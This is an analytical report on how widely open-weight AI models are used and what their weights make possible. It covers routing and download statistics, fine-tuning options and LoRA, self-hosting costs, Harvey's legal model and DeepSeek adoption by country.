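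A routing service's logs can greatly overstate the open share of token use if developers route open-model traffic more often than closed-model traffic. Suppose developers use 1,000 tokens in total, 800 on closed models and 200 on open ones. If a tenth of the closed tokens and half of the open ones pass through the service, it handles 80 closed tokens and 100 open ones. Open models then account for 56% of the tokens in its logs, but only 20% of all tokens used.

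DeepSeek's low prices attract companies that already use AI. It charges as little as $0.15 per million input tokens, against $2 for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and $4 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to The Dong-A Ilbo. Lindy, a start-up, moved all of its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek, and its chief executive told CNBC that the switch saves millions. A switch like this moves many tokens at once but doesn't add a new AI user.

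Like Ramp, OpenRouter misses open-weight models that companies run on their own servers. Aubakirova and colleagues acknowledge that this matters most for small models, which are the easiest to run at home or in an office. OpenRouter also misses closed-model contracts, and Nagle and Yue conclude that, on balance, its data probably overstate the open share. Menlo's much lower figure of 19% for September 2026, which should include some self-hosted use, supports their conclusion.

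### What Hugging Face downloads measure

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) covers Hugging Face's complete download history from June 2020 to August 2025, a total of 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models. Several of the researchers work for Hugging Face, which gave them more precise records than the public counts.

To clean the records, they counted at most one download per user, per model, per day, so a program that fetches the same file every hour adds one download a day. They also dropped models with fewer than 200 total downloads. For most of the analysis, they ignored downloads of any model more than a year old, because old software keeps fetching old models that nobody is using.

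| Who published the model | All downloads since June 2020 | Downloads of models created August 2024–August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Users with no listed affiliation | 38.7% | 33.8% |
| International or online groups | 11.3% | 23.8% |
| Chinese developers | 6.3% | 17.1% |
| American developers | 27.5% | 15.8% |

China's lead over the United States among recent models is small in these data, at 1.3 percentage points. Stanford researchers have cited the same two percentages, so their figures don't independently confirm the lead. Users and online groups that the table assigns to no country account for more than half of the downloads. The largest publisher of recent models was lmstudio-community, with 16.4%, ahead of DeepSeek with 9.6% and Qwen with 4.6%. That group repackages other developers' models for personal computers, so a Chinese model downloaded from it does not count as Chinese in this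 table.

Many of the downloaded files have little to do with the language models that companies buy. The most downloaded recent releases include DeepSeek-R1, but also the image generator Stable Diffusion and versions of Llama and Qwen with a billion parameters or fewer. Over the whole period, one of the two most downloaded models was a tool that finds faces and other objects so that software can touch up generated images.

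Download counts also don't show how a model is used afterwards. The study's clearest example is vLLM, a popular program for running models, whose automated tests regularly download OPT-125M, a small, old model from Meta. Each test adds to the model's count, although no person is using its answers. Someone who tries a model once and deletes it counts the same as a hospital that uses it every day for a year.

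Download counts can understate use by far more than they overstate it. More than 40 companies host DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash on OpenRouter, according to DonanımHaber, and the model processed 41 trillion tokens there in one week of October. Each host needs to download the weights only once, so about 40 downloads could supply all of that traffic, the same number that 40 students would add by trying a model on their laptops.

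Longpre and colleagues have become more careful about what they infer from downloads. The original version of *Economies of Open Intelligence* called downloads "by far the most reliable metric" and described shifts in "market power". The revised version, submitted for anonymous peer review, refers to usage share instead and treats downloads as a proxy for attention and reuse, explicitly not as equivalent to deployment, API calls or revenue. Both versions reject OpenRouter as an alternative because it has a limited range of models and users, and its data favour models that have no API elsewhere.

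Download counts also exclude closed models such as Claude, which can't be downloaded. They can help show whether Qwen is more popular than Llama, but not how much open-weight models are used compared with closed ones.

Some researchers instead count the modified models, or derivatives, that people upload to Hugging Face. Stanford researchers found that 63% of the new fine-tuned models uploaded in September 2025 had a Chinese base model. Making a derivative takes more effort than downloading a file, so derivative counts are better evidence that developers are building on Chinese weights. They don't show how many people use these models, because one hobbyist can upload dozens of variants, and a bank that fine-tunes a model for its own staff will probably keep it private.

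### Nagle and Yue's missing savings

Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue used OpenRouter's records to study why customers pay for closed models when cheaper open ones score nearly as well. Between May and September 2025, open models handled an average of 20.7% of OpenRouter's tokens but brought in only 4.2% of the revenue. Weighted by use, open models cost about a sixth as much as closed models and scored about 90% as high on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions.

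They then looked for closed models that an open model beat on both price and performance. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, for example, scored 0.67 on GPQA and cost $2.00 per million input tokens, while Alibaba's Qwen 235B scored 0.75 and cost $0.18. Customers still used GPT-4.1 far more than Qwen.

For each week from June to August, the researchers checked whether each closed model had an open alternative that was cheaper and scored higher on a given benchmark. If it did, they moved all of the closed model's tokens to the open one and multiplied the tokens by the difference in price. Otherwise, they left the tokens with the closed model. They did this with four benchmarks and with three rules for choosing among suitable open models: the highest score, the lowest price, or the best ratio of score to price.

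The hypothetical switch would have cut spending by 57% to 80%, with a median of 71%. On OpenRouter, the savings would have been about $32 million over 14 weeks. The estimate for the whole market applies the 71% median to $35.1 billion of spending in 2025, a total extrapolated from a Menlo survey figure. This gives the headline figure of $24.8 billion in forgone savings.

The calculation omits the costs of switching, such as rewriting prompts, testing the new model, retraining staff and negotiating a contract. Nagle and Yue acknowledge this, and interpret the $24.8 billion as the value customers implicitly place on everything it omits, including switching costs, trust in a vendor and having someone to hold liable if things go wrong. They also list mistakes customers may be making, such as believing that using an open model exposes a company's data to competitors. Their data can't separate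 good reasons from mistakes, so the figure doesn't measure wasted money.

The benchmarks are probably the weakest part of the matching. More than 80% of the Claude tokens in Aubakirova and colleagues' data went to programming and technology, but none of Nagle and Yue's four benchmarks tests whether a model can find and fix a fault in a large existing program. Their coding benchmark, LiveCodeBench, uses short competition problems. A developer may have good reason to pay for Claude even if Qwen scores higher on those problems.

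They also ran the exercise in reverse, which bears more directly on what open weights had already achieved. If every open model had disappeared and its users had moved to the cheapest closed model that performed at least as well, total spending would have risen by only 1.0% to 3.5%. Across the whole market, that is $350 million to $1.23 billion. The amount is small partly because open models had few users, and many of those users could have moved to cheap closed models such as Google's Gemini Flash Lite. Users could therefore have captured some of the forgone savings without open weights, by switching from an old closed model to a newer, cheaper one.

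This reverse estimate leaves out several benefits. It assumes that closed developers would not have raised their prices without open models to compete with, and it omits models that companies run or fine-tune themselves. It also measures money saved by existing users, so it excludes people who would not have used AI at the closed price.

A year later, many OpenRouter users have switched to open models, much as Nagle and Yue simulated. Newer open models are also better, so it is hard to tell how much of the shift came from customers noticing savings that were already available. The shift has been much larger on OpenRouter than in Menlo's survey, plausibly because switching is easier there. A developer on OpenRouter can change the model's name in a request, while a large company may have to repeat its security review and legal checks.

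### How this fits with a small share of spending

Nagle and Yue found that open-weight models accounted for 21% of tokens and 4% of revenue in mid-2025, close to the 19% and 4% that Menlo found among enterprises a year later. Nagle and Yue measured both shares from the same requests, so the gap between them can't be due to survey respondents misremembering.

At Menlo's average prices, open models would account for only about 26% of spending on OpenRouter even if they had 65% of its tokens. Asplund (2026), in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, estimates that OpenRouter's own income per token fell by about 60% after March as Chinese models became dominant on the platform.

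OpenRouter also handles only about 5% of the market Menlo describes. Its 172 trillion tokens in the October week amount to about 740 trillion a month, while Menlo's estimates imply roughly 15,000 trillion. If 65% of OpenRouter's tokens go to open models, open models would need only a 17% share of the remaining tokens to have 19% overall. If Menlo's total is three times too high, OpenRouter handles about 15% of the market, and open models would need about 11% of the rest to reach the same overall share.

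Both versions of this calculation overstate OpenRouter's enterprise use, because they count all of its traffic as enterprise use, including role-play. Spending records also suggest that OpenRouter is a small part of enterprise use. Nolan reported that only about 6% of the businesses on Ramp that buy AI paid any model-serving platform in July, when Chinese models handled about 60% of American companies' tokens on OpenRouter.

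## Fine-tuning and building applications without the weights

A developer who uses DeepSeek through OpenRouter never handles the model's weights. If most users of open-weight models work this way, it isn't clear why they should care whether anyone can download the model. Dario Amodei argued in 2025 that they shouldn't care.

### The "red herring" argument

In July 2025 the journalist Alex Kantrowitz interviewed Amodei on the Big Technology Podcast, and The Singju Post (2025) published a transcript. Kantrowitz asked whether open models might become good enough for customers to use instead of Anthropic's. Amodei called open source "a red herring". He said that when a new model comes out, he asks only whether it is better than Anthropic's at the things that matter. He didn't think it mattered that DeepSeek's model was open.

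His reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. Programmers can read the source code of ordinary open software, and their improvements add up. Nobody can read a model's weights in that way, so publishing them brings fewer of the usual benefits.
2. Large models have to run in the cloud, whether they are open or closed.
3. Running them costs money, and someone has to do the engineering that makes them fast, so an open model isn't free.
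4. Cloud services increasingly let customers of closed models do what people want the weights for, such as fine-tuning. Anthropic was also looking at ways to let customers examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while producing an answer.
5. What matters in choosing a model is therefore how good it is and what it costs to use, and not whether the weights are public.

Amodei himself spoke only of quality, but his point that hosting isn't free makes price relevant too. Lichtenberg (2025) covered the interview for Fortune in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang* and reported only the point about opacity, which has the least to do with what a paying customer needs.

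The points about hosting are right for the largest models. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, reports that Kimi K3's weights fill 1.56 terabytes. When Moonshot published them, most hosts charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. That input price is higher than the $2 OpenAI was charging for GPT-6.1 Sol in October. Small models are different because many run on a single chip or a good laptop.

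### What an application developer does

Suppose a furniture shop wants an assistant that answers customers' questions about deliveries and returns. The developer starts with prompting, which means writing instructions that go to the model along with every question. The developer might tell the model to keep answers short, never promise a refund, and pass angry customers to a person.

The model has no information about the shop's returns policy, so the developer adds retrieval. When a customer asks about returning a mattress, the shop's software searches its documents for the relevant paragraph and puts it into the prompt.

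Tool use lets the assistant find out where a particular sofa is. The developer describes an order-lookup function in the prompt. To call it, the model outputs a request with the order number in a fixed format. The shop's software looks up the order and returns the result to the model as text.

The developer also needs an evaluation to tell whether a change helped. This usually means collecting a few hundred realistic questions, deciding what a good answer to each would contain, and running the assistant on all of them after every change.

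All of this works by sending text to the model and getting text back, so a closed model will do. Fine-tuning is different because it changes the weights. A developer might try it if the assistant keeps getting the tone wrong, or if the instructions have become too slow and expensive to send. In *Allowlist request*, a post on Google's developer forum, a company building a real-time AI interviewer said it had reached the limits of prompting Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and wanted to tune the model to match its style and decisions. It didn't ask for the weights. Fine-tuning requires access to them, but Google can do the training on a developer's behalf.

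### Hosted fine-tuning

In hosted fine-tuning, the customer uploads examples and the provider trains and runs an adapted version of the model. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* describes the usual procedure. The customer prepares a file of example requests, each with the answer the model should give, and chooses a Gemini model and a few settings. Google recommends at least 100 to 500 examples. It trains the adapted version on its own computers, keeps the weights, and gives the customer an endpoint, which is an address where the customer's software sends requests.

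This method is called supervised fine-tuning because the examples contain the right answers. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer instead supplies a way of scoring answers. On Amazon's cloud, the scorer can be a short program or another model, according to AWS's *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*. The model attempts each task, the scorer grades the attempts, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This suits tasks where checking an answer is easier than writing one, such as producing code that has to pass tests. However, it takes more expertise, and Microsoft advises most customers to start with supervised fine-tuning.

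Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, makes fine-tuning much cheaper. A language model keeps most of its weights in large matrices, which are grids of numbers. Full fine-tuning adjusts every number in them. LoRA leaves each original matrix W as it is and adds a correction made from two thin matrices, B and A:

**W′ = W + BA**

If W has *d* rows and *k* columns, then B has *d* rows and *r* columns, and A has *r* rows and *k* columns. Their product BA has the same shape as W, so it can be added to W. The developer sets *r*, called the rank, to a low number. Training changes only B and A, which together contain *r* × (*d* + *k*) numbers, compared with *d* × *k* in W.

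For one matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, the counts are:

| Method | Numbers trained | Share of the matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 | 100% |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 | 0.4% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 64 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 524,288 | 3.1% |

A low rank limits how far the correction can change the model. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* recommends LoRA because it costs less and needs less data, but notes that full fine-tuning can reach higher quality because it adjusts all the weights. Google asks Gemini customers to choose an "adapter size", which sets the same trade-off. A larger adapter can learn harder tasks but needs more examples and training time.

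LoRA also makes the adapted model cheap to run, because a host can keep one copy of W in memory and add each customer's B and A when that customer sends a request. If a hundred customers each fully fine-tuned Kimi K3 instead, the host would have to store a hundred 1.56-terabyte files.

However, B and A are useless without W, because training fits the correction to that exact matrix. If a provider retires the original model, a customer without W can no longer use the fine-tuned model, even with a copy of B and A.

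### Which closed models customers can still tune

OpenAI is phasing out its self-serve fine-tuning service, although Amodei expected clouds to offer more and more fine-tuning of closed models. According to its published timetable, OpenAI closed the service to new customers on 7 May 2026. On 2 July it cut off organisations that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. From 6 January 2027, the remaining customers will be unable to start new training jobs.

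Eight days after that, OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, along with every version that customers have fine-tuned. It gave three months' notice, although its stated minimum for generally available models is six. It recommends GPT-6 Luna as a replacement, but customers who switch will lose their fine-tuning. Some may be able to keep an old model running longer by buying dedicated capacity.

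OpenAI already let developers fine-tune only a few models. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a thread on the company's forum, one developer pointed out that supervised tuning was available only for the GPT-4.1 models and reinforcement tuning only for o4-mini, an older reasoning model. Another said OpenAI had set a date in 2026 for switching off o4-mini.

Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud and has kept fine-tuning available for longer. In February 2026 it extended training on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini for existing customers, according to a post on its blog, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026). In May it moved reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 out of preview, though customers still need approval to use it (Microsoft, 2026).

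Google still offers supervised tuning, but customers have had to wait for it on newer models. In *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*, a customer running a tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro in a live product faced a shutdown on 17 June 2026, with no Gemini 3 model available for tuning. The company with the AI interviewer also found that only 2.5 models were available. Google's instructions now use Gemini 3.5 Flash, from its faster and cheaper line, as their example.

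Anthropic offers very little fine-tuning. In mid-2026, AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* listed only one Claude model, Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from March 2024 that customers could tune in only one region. The other models listed were Amazon's own and several versions of Meta's Llama.

Closed developers still sell fine-tuning, but mostly on models that are older or smaller than their best. This is a problem for Amodei's argument, because customers often can't fine-tune the best closed models.

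### Uses that need the weights

Researchers want more from a model than most businesses do, so their work shows most of what published weights make possible. Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) sorted researchers' work with language models into eight uses in *The Use of Open Models in Research*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

| Use | What researchers do | Is a closed model enough? |
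|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Send inputs and study the outputs | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further for a task or field | Only in a limited form |
| Examination | Study what happens inside the model | Only in a limited form |
| Continued pretraining | Train on more text to widen its general knowledge | No |
| Compression | Make the model more efficient | No |
| Combination | Join models, or link text with images | No |
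| Hardware benchmarking | Measure how models and chips perform together | No |
| Modification | Change the model itself in other ways | No |

Closed developers could offer more of this through their APIs, including the access to activations that Amodei mentioned. Miller and colleagues think these developers have good commercial reasons not to, since closer access to a model could expose valuable intellectual property.

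Some of these research uses, most clearly compression, matter to businesses too. A model with 7 billion weights takes up about 14 gigabytes if each weight uses 16 bits. Rounding the weights to 4 bits cuts that to 3.5 gigabytes, small enough for an ordinary laptop, usually with some loss of quality. Customers of a closed model can choose only among the sizes the developer sells.

Having the weights also lets a company train a model with any method and any data, inside its own software. It can also train away the model's refusals, which is useful to criminals as well as to novelists writing horror stories.

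Businesses also want weights for reasons that have little to do with changing the model. A company with the weights can run the model on its own premises without a network connection, so no data leaves the building. With a closed model, the company could do this only if the developer agreed to install it there. Many companies don't need to keep their data on site. AWS promises to keep a customer's data within its environment during fine-tuning, which is enough for companies whose rules allow a trusted cloud provider.

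A company with the weights can also keep using the same version indefinitely. This matters if it has spent months testing a model for a task such as reading medical claims and would have to repeat the tests on a replacement. Similarly, researchers cannot replicate a finding about a closed model after its developer switches the model off.

A company using an open-weight model can take its fine-tuning to another host if it has a copy of its B and A, because the new host can download the same W.

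### Hosts need the weights even when users don't

A user of an open-weight model may never need the weights, but companies need them to host it. Any company with enough chips can host the model if the licence allows it, whereas the developer of a closed model decides who may sell access. Competition among hosts does not necessarily lower prices across the whole market.

Willison noted that seven hosts were offering Kimi K3 on OpenRouter the day Moonshot released the weights, though most charged the same as Moonshot. Under K3's licence, a company that sells access to models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million in any 12 months. This requirement covers every large host, so Moonshot keeps some control over who competes with it.

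Amazon's Bedrock service offers reinforcement fine-tuning on three models: its own Nova 2 Lite, Alibaba's Qwen3 32B and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20B. In March 2026 Amazon added managed fine-tuning for 12 more models to another service, SageMaker, according to AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models* (2026). All 12 have open weights, and they include models from OpenAI, Alibaba and Meta, as well as smaller Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek trained to reason like its R1.

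Some of the cloud fine-tuning that is supposed to make open weights unnecessary depends on open weights. A customer who tunes Qwen on Amazon's cloud uploads examples and gets back a working model, as Amodei described, and doesn't need the weights. But Amazon can provide this service because Alibaba published them.

### How many people use them

Good counts of the firms that fine-tune models are hard to find, and cloud companies' figures are vague. In February 2026, davevoutila wrote that hundreds of Microsoft's customers had run trillions of tokens through tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Google Cloud points customers to a post about "hundreds of organizations" tuning Gemini. These are marketing claims about particular models, so the totals must be higher, but hundreds is a small number for two of the world's largest cloud companies. OpenAI's decision to close its fine-tuning service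 also suggests that demand was modest, though the company may have had other reasons.

Those who do fine-tune often want a small model that does one task cheaply. CoStar, a property company, tuned Ministral-3B, a small model from the French developer Mistral, for searches on its site Homes.com, according to Microsoft. It needed fast responses to very many requests and wanted to pay less than a frontier model would cost. CoStar tuned the model on Microsoft's cloud, so it needed a host that offered the model but not its own copy of the weights.

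The CSET study shows heavy use of weights in research. Miller and colleagues reviewed about 550 papers from 2019 to 2024 that mentioned one of eight families of open models, and found 258 that used a model in ways that required its weights. That count includes a few papers twice because they used more than one family. In the 137 papers they reviewed that used closed models, researchers did almost nothing except prompt them.

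The study is good evidence about what people use weights for but poor evidence about how many people need them. The researchers selected only papers that required weights, so the sample can't show what share of all AI research requires them. They also left out use outside published research. Nearly 90% of the papers had an author at a university. About half had one at a company, but a company's research group may want things that its customer-service department doesn't.

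People who run models at home have different reasons. In *Open AI in the Wild*, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) studied r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run and customise open models on their own computers. They collected about 52,500 posts and 732,000 comments from March 2023 to January 2025, used software to sort them by topic, and closely analysed 134 posts and 2,270 comments.

Members wanted control most. Some complained that unannounced changes to a closed model's API had broken their work, or that the same prompt produced very different answers. One used a model in therapy and had to keep patients' information private. Others resented the safety filters on closed models, sometimes because they wanted to write horror or sexual role-play. Many enjoyed experimenting without worrying about usage charges.

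They also said open models were difficult to install, often weaker in general ability, and worse in languages other than English, all good reasons to use a closed model. These members were enthusiasts, and an ordinary office worker would presumably have less patience with such problems. The discussions end in January 2025, so members' remarks about quality don't reflect the much stronger models released since.

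The forum provides evidence against Amodei's claim that improvements to open models don't build on one another as they do in open-source software. When the creator of the WizardVicunaLM model lacked the computing power to train larger versions, other members donated theirs. They trained versions with 7, 13 and 30 billion weights and shared compressed copies, without having to understand what each weight did.

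### Harvey's legal model

Tenet, the legal model that Harvey built on Kimi K3, would have been hard to make from a closed model. Harvey trained it for long legal tasks with the hosting firm Fireworks AI, according to Harvey's *Tenet Research Preview*. The Next Web's *Harvey’s first in-house model for legal work is here* reported that Harvey designed Tenet to displace OpenAI's models in Harvey's own product, even though OpenAI is one of its investors.

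The training set contained about 1,750 simulated legal assignments. Each had a short instruction like one a partner might give a junior lawyer, a folder of client documents with the legal problems scattered among them, and a marking scheme averaging about 50 points. The model searched the files, drafted the work and saved it, sometimes taking more than 1,000 steps. Another Kimi model marked the results, and training favoured attempts that scored well without using too many tokens. Harvey used no customer data.

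Harvey trained a rank-64 LoRA across the whole of K3 on about 150 Nvidia B300 chips over two months. Assuming each chip rented for $6 an hour, the chips would have cost about $1.3 million. Harvey also had to pay lawyers to write and check the assignments. That is a lot of money for most companies, but tiny compared with the cost of pretraining a model like K3.

Tenet fully completed almost twice as many test assignments as K3, an increase of nine percentage points. Those figures imply that Tenet still fails to fully complete about four assignments in five. It costs slightly more to use, at $5.92 per assignment compared with $5.62 for K3, according to Fireworks AI.

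These are the companies' own results on a test that Harvey designed, and Harvey describes Tenet as a research preview. On an outside test of corporate legal work, Harvey ran Tenet in its own software but compared it with other models' published scores. K3's published score was 58.8%, but the unmodified K3 scored 67.5% in Harvey's software. Part of Tenet's advantage on that test therefore came from better tools around the model, which Harvey could have built without the weights.

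Harvey benefited from having a choice of partners in two of its smaller projects. With Applied Compute, it trained Zhipu's GLM-5.2 to pull information from large document sets. Harvey says this model beat the strongest alternatives on citation accuracy by 12 points, at about a tenth of the cost. With Engram, it trained a Qwen model to remember a law firm's past work. With closed models, Harvey would have needed each developer to offer that kind of training.

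K3's licence does not make clear whether selling an AI legal assistant counts as selling access to a model. If it does, Harvey needs Moonshot's agreement, because it takes in more than $350 million a year, far above the licence's $20 million threshold.

### What self-hosting costs

A calculation can test the hosting part of Amodei's argument. A company that wants to use Kimi K3 can either pay a host by the token or rent a server and run the model itself. A server with eight B300 chips has about 2.3 terabytes of memory, enough to hold the weights and process many requests at once.

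The calculation uses K3's API prices at its release and three assumptions:

- Each chip costs $6 an hour to rent, so the server costs $48 an hour, or $35,040 for a month of 730 hours.
- The company sends nine input tokens for every output token. At $3 and $15 per million, the API then costs an average of 0.9 × $3 + 0.1 × $15 = $4.20 per million tokens.
- At full load, the server handles 10,000 tokens a second of this mix, or about 26.3 billion a month.

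The result depends on utilisation, the share of the server's capacity that the company actually uses over the month.

| Utilisation | Tokens a month | Server rental | Same tokens through the API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.6 billion | $35,040 | $11,000 |
| 25% | 6.6 billion | $35,040 | $27,600 |
| 32% | 8.3 billion | $35,040 | $35,000 |
| 50% | 13.1 billion | $35,040 | $55,200 |
| 75% | 19.7 billion | $35,040 | $82,800 |

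The company breaks even at about 32% utilization. A 40-hour working week is only 24% of the hours in a week, so a server that only office staff use would fall short even if they kept it full from nine to five. A host can do better because it serves many customers, some of whom are awake or running automated jobs at any hour.

If paying staff to maintain the server adds $20,000 a month, break-even rises to about 50%, or 13.1 billion tokens a month. AT&T, which uses 45 billion tokens a day, would reach that in seven hours, but a company whose employees use a chatbot to tidy up their emails would use far fewer tokens in a month.

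The assumption about speed matters most. If the server handled only 5,000 tokens a second, a company with the same staff costs would have to run it at full load day and night to break even. A smaller model can run on a cheaper server, but hosts also charge less for smaller models.

Home users make the same calculation. One member of r/LocalLLaMA reported that processing 8 billion tokens at home had cost $20 in electricity, compared with $400 through the cheapest API. Another calculated that an Apple computer would have to run at full capacity for six years to pay for itself against OpenAI's prices. These estimates are consistent because the first covers only electricity, while the second includes the price of the machine. Running a model at home is cheap for someone who already owns the hardware and uses it heavily.

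### Where the argument holds and where it fails

Amodei's argument holds for most businesses that use AI. The furniture shop can build its assistant with prompting, retrieval and tools. It probably doesn't send enough tokens to justify running its own server, and it can put its customer records in a cloud it already trusts. It should choose the model that answers its customers best for the money.

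The argument that developers can do without the weights fails for organisations that can't send their data to an outside computer, researchers who need to look inside a model or change it, and companies that must keep an approved version for years. It is also weak for companies like Harvey that want to train a strong model in their own way, and for companies with enough steady traffic to keep their own servers busy. Such organisations are probably few compared with all the businesses that use AI, though some of them use a great many tokens.

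The argument about fine-tuning has become less convincing since 2025, because OpenAI is withdrawing its fine-tuning service and Anthropic's best models aren't among those Amazon lets customers fine-tune. A business can still fine-tune a recent model in the cloud without hosting it, but that model will often be open-weight.

The argument also leaves out third-party hosts. A company that rents Qwen may not need a copy of the weights, but if Alibaba had kept them private, the company could have rented Qwen only from Alibaba or from sellers Alibaba had approved.

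## Whether releases add new users or shift existing ones

Open-weight releases can add AI users directly and, through competition, by making closed models cheaper. An estimate of additional adoption has to include both:

**Additional adoption = open-model users who would otherwise have used no AI + users closed developers gain because open competition lowers their prices**

### A worked example

In an invented example, 110 of 1,000 firms that use AI rely on open-weight models and the rest on closed ones. Of the 110, 22 couldn't have used a closed model, because they can't send their data to its developer or couldn't have afforded the price. The releases therefore added those 22 firms directly, while the other 88 would have bought a closed model anyway.

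Suppose also that competition from open models has made closed models 20% cheaper than they would have been, and that for every 10% off the price, 3% of closed developers' customers are firms that would not otherwise use AI. The lower price then accounts for 6% of the 890 firms, or about 53. Altogether the releases added about 75 firms, and 925 firms would be using AI without the releases.

Most of the additional users in this example are customers of closed developers. The total depends heavily on the two assumptions:

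| Open users with no alternative | Cut in closed prices caused by open models | Firms added directly | Firms added through prices | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 5% | 20% | 6 | 53 | 59 |
| 20% | None | 22 | 0 | 22 |
| 20% | 20% | 22 | 53 | 75 |
| 50% | 20% | 55 | 53 | 108 |

The 5% rows look more realistic than the others for American companies that rent open-weight models, because nearly all the businesses on Ramp that paid a model-serving platform also paid Anthropic or OpenAI. Ramp's data doesn't cover companies that run models on their own servers, and these are more likely to have data they can't send to an outside provider. But if few users of open models lacked an alternative, most of the additional adoption has to come from lower prices for closed models.

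Counting firms also misses extra use by existing customers, such as a company that pays for Claude and starts using DeepSeek for jobs that would be too expensive on Claude. The same calculation can be done with tokens instead of firms, and would probably show more new use from open-weight models.

### Countries where DeepSeek is popular

People are most likely to lack an alternative to open-weight models in countries where American developers don't offer their services or where few people can pay for them. Microsoft publishes the most detailed estimates of AI use by country. Its *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) defines adoption as the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during the period. Microsoft estimates this share from telemetry, the usage data its software sends back, and adjusts for differences in devices, internet access and population.

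Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) also estimates DeepSeek's market share by country. The share was highest in China and in places where American services face restrictions, and DeepSeek use in Africa was two to four times as high as in other regions. AP's *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says* (2026) gives its share as 11% to 14% in Ethiopia, Zimbabwe, Uganda and Niger, and reports that Microsoft's researchers credited DeepSeek with wider AI adoption across the developing world.

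If DeepSeek was bringing in many new people, adoption should have risen quickly where it was popular. Microsoft's own figures for 2025 show little sign of that:

| Country | DeepSeek's market share | Adoption, first half of 2025 | Adoption, second half | Rise in points | Rise relative to first half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 89% | 15.4% | 16.3% | 0.9 | 6% |
| Belarus | 56% | 7.6% | 8.4% | 0.8 | 11% |
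| Cuba | 49% | 5.7% | 6.1% | 0.4 | 7% |
| Russia | 43% | 7.6% | 8.0% | 0.4 | 5% |
| Iran | About 25% | 9.6% | 10.7% | 1.1 | 11% |
| Syria | About 23% | 6.7% | 7.1% | 0.4 | 6% |
| South Korea | Minimal | 25.9% | 30.7% | 4.8 | 19% |
| World | | 15.1% | 16.3% | 1.2 | 8% |

In all six countries where DeepSeek was strong, adoption rose by fewer percentage points than it did worldwide. Countries that start low tend to gain fewer points, so the last column is a fairer comparison. By that measure, adoption grew faster in Belarus and Iran than it did worldwide, and more slowly in the other four.

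The comparison can't show how DeepSeek's arrival affected adoption because it includes no earlier period. DeepSeek released R1, the model that made it famous, on 20 January 2025, and both half-years come after that. Any burst of new users in the first weeks would already be in the first half-year's figures. Adoption in Cuba or Russia might also have stagnated without DeepSeek.

The figures set an upper limit on how many people DeepSeek could have brought to AI directly by the end of 2025. If its market share is a share of users, about 4.7% of working-age people in Belarus used it (56% of 8.4%), as did about 3% in Cuba and less than 1% in Ethiopia. Some of them would otherwise have used another chatbot. But if even half of DeepSeek's users in Belarus came to AI because of it, they would make up more than a quarter of the country's AI users, which would be a large effect.

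The adoption gap between rich and poor countries has kept growing. In the first half of 2025, adoption was 22.9% in the Global North, Microsoft's term for the richer countries, and 13.1% in the Global South. By the second quarter of 2026 it was 28.8% and 16.2%, according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). The gap widened from 9.8 to 12.6 percentage points, although adoption grew by about a quarter in both groups. Microsoft blames unreliable electricity, poor internet access and a lack of digital skills, according to *South Africa Leads Africa in Generative AI Adoption*. Free weights don't remove any of these obstacles, though a small model that runs offline can help where the connection is bad.

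Microsoft's estimates for individual African countries are also shaky. It reported that adoption rose from 6.4% to 6.8% in each of eight countries, including Ethiopia, Sudan, Tanzania and Uganda, and from 8.7% to 9.3% in each of twelve West African countries, including Nigeria and Mauritania. Microsoft probably estimated one value for each group of neighbours and applied it to every member. If so, the figures can't show whether a country with more DeepSeek users gained more AI users than its neighbours.

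Other methods give very different results. *Kenya Records World's Highest AI Usage at 97.5%* (Whitehead, 2026) reports a survey in which 97.5% of online adults in Kenya had used an AI tool in the past month, while Microsoft put adoption in Kenya at 8.7%. Microsoft's figure is a share of everyone of working age, and the survey covered only people who are online, but that difference is unlikely to explain an elevenfold gap.

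### The weights or the free chatbot

Most people who use DeepSeek on a phone use the company's free app, which relies on a model running on DeepSeek's own computers, and have never downloaded a model themselves. DeepSeek could have offered the same app while keeping the weights private, and these users would hardly have noticed.

Microsoft attributes DeepSeek's success in poorer countries to its public weights, its free chatbot that doesn't require a credit card, and its promotion in Africa by Huawei and other Chinese companies through partnerships and telecom services. AP added that DeepSeek's popularity in many places coincided with its being the default chatbot on Chinese-made phones. Being free and the default is enough to explain a lot of use, and a company can offer a closed model on the same terms.

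Closed models can add new users too. South Korea had the largest rise in AI adoption of any country in the second half of 2025, with hardly any use of DeepSeek. Microsoft credits government policy, a craze for ChatGPT images in the style of the Japanese animation studio Ghibli, and models' improved Korean. On a benchmark taken from the Korean university entrance exam, GPT-3.5 scored 16, GPT-4o 75 and GPT-5 100. This improvement gave people who had found chatbots useless in Korean a reason to use one.

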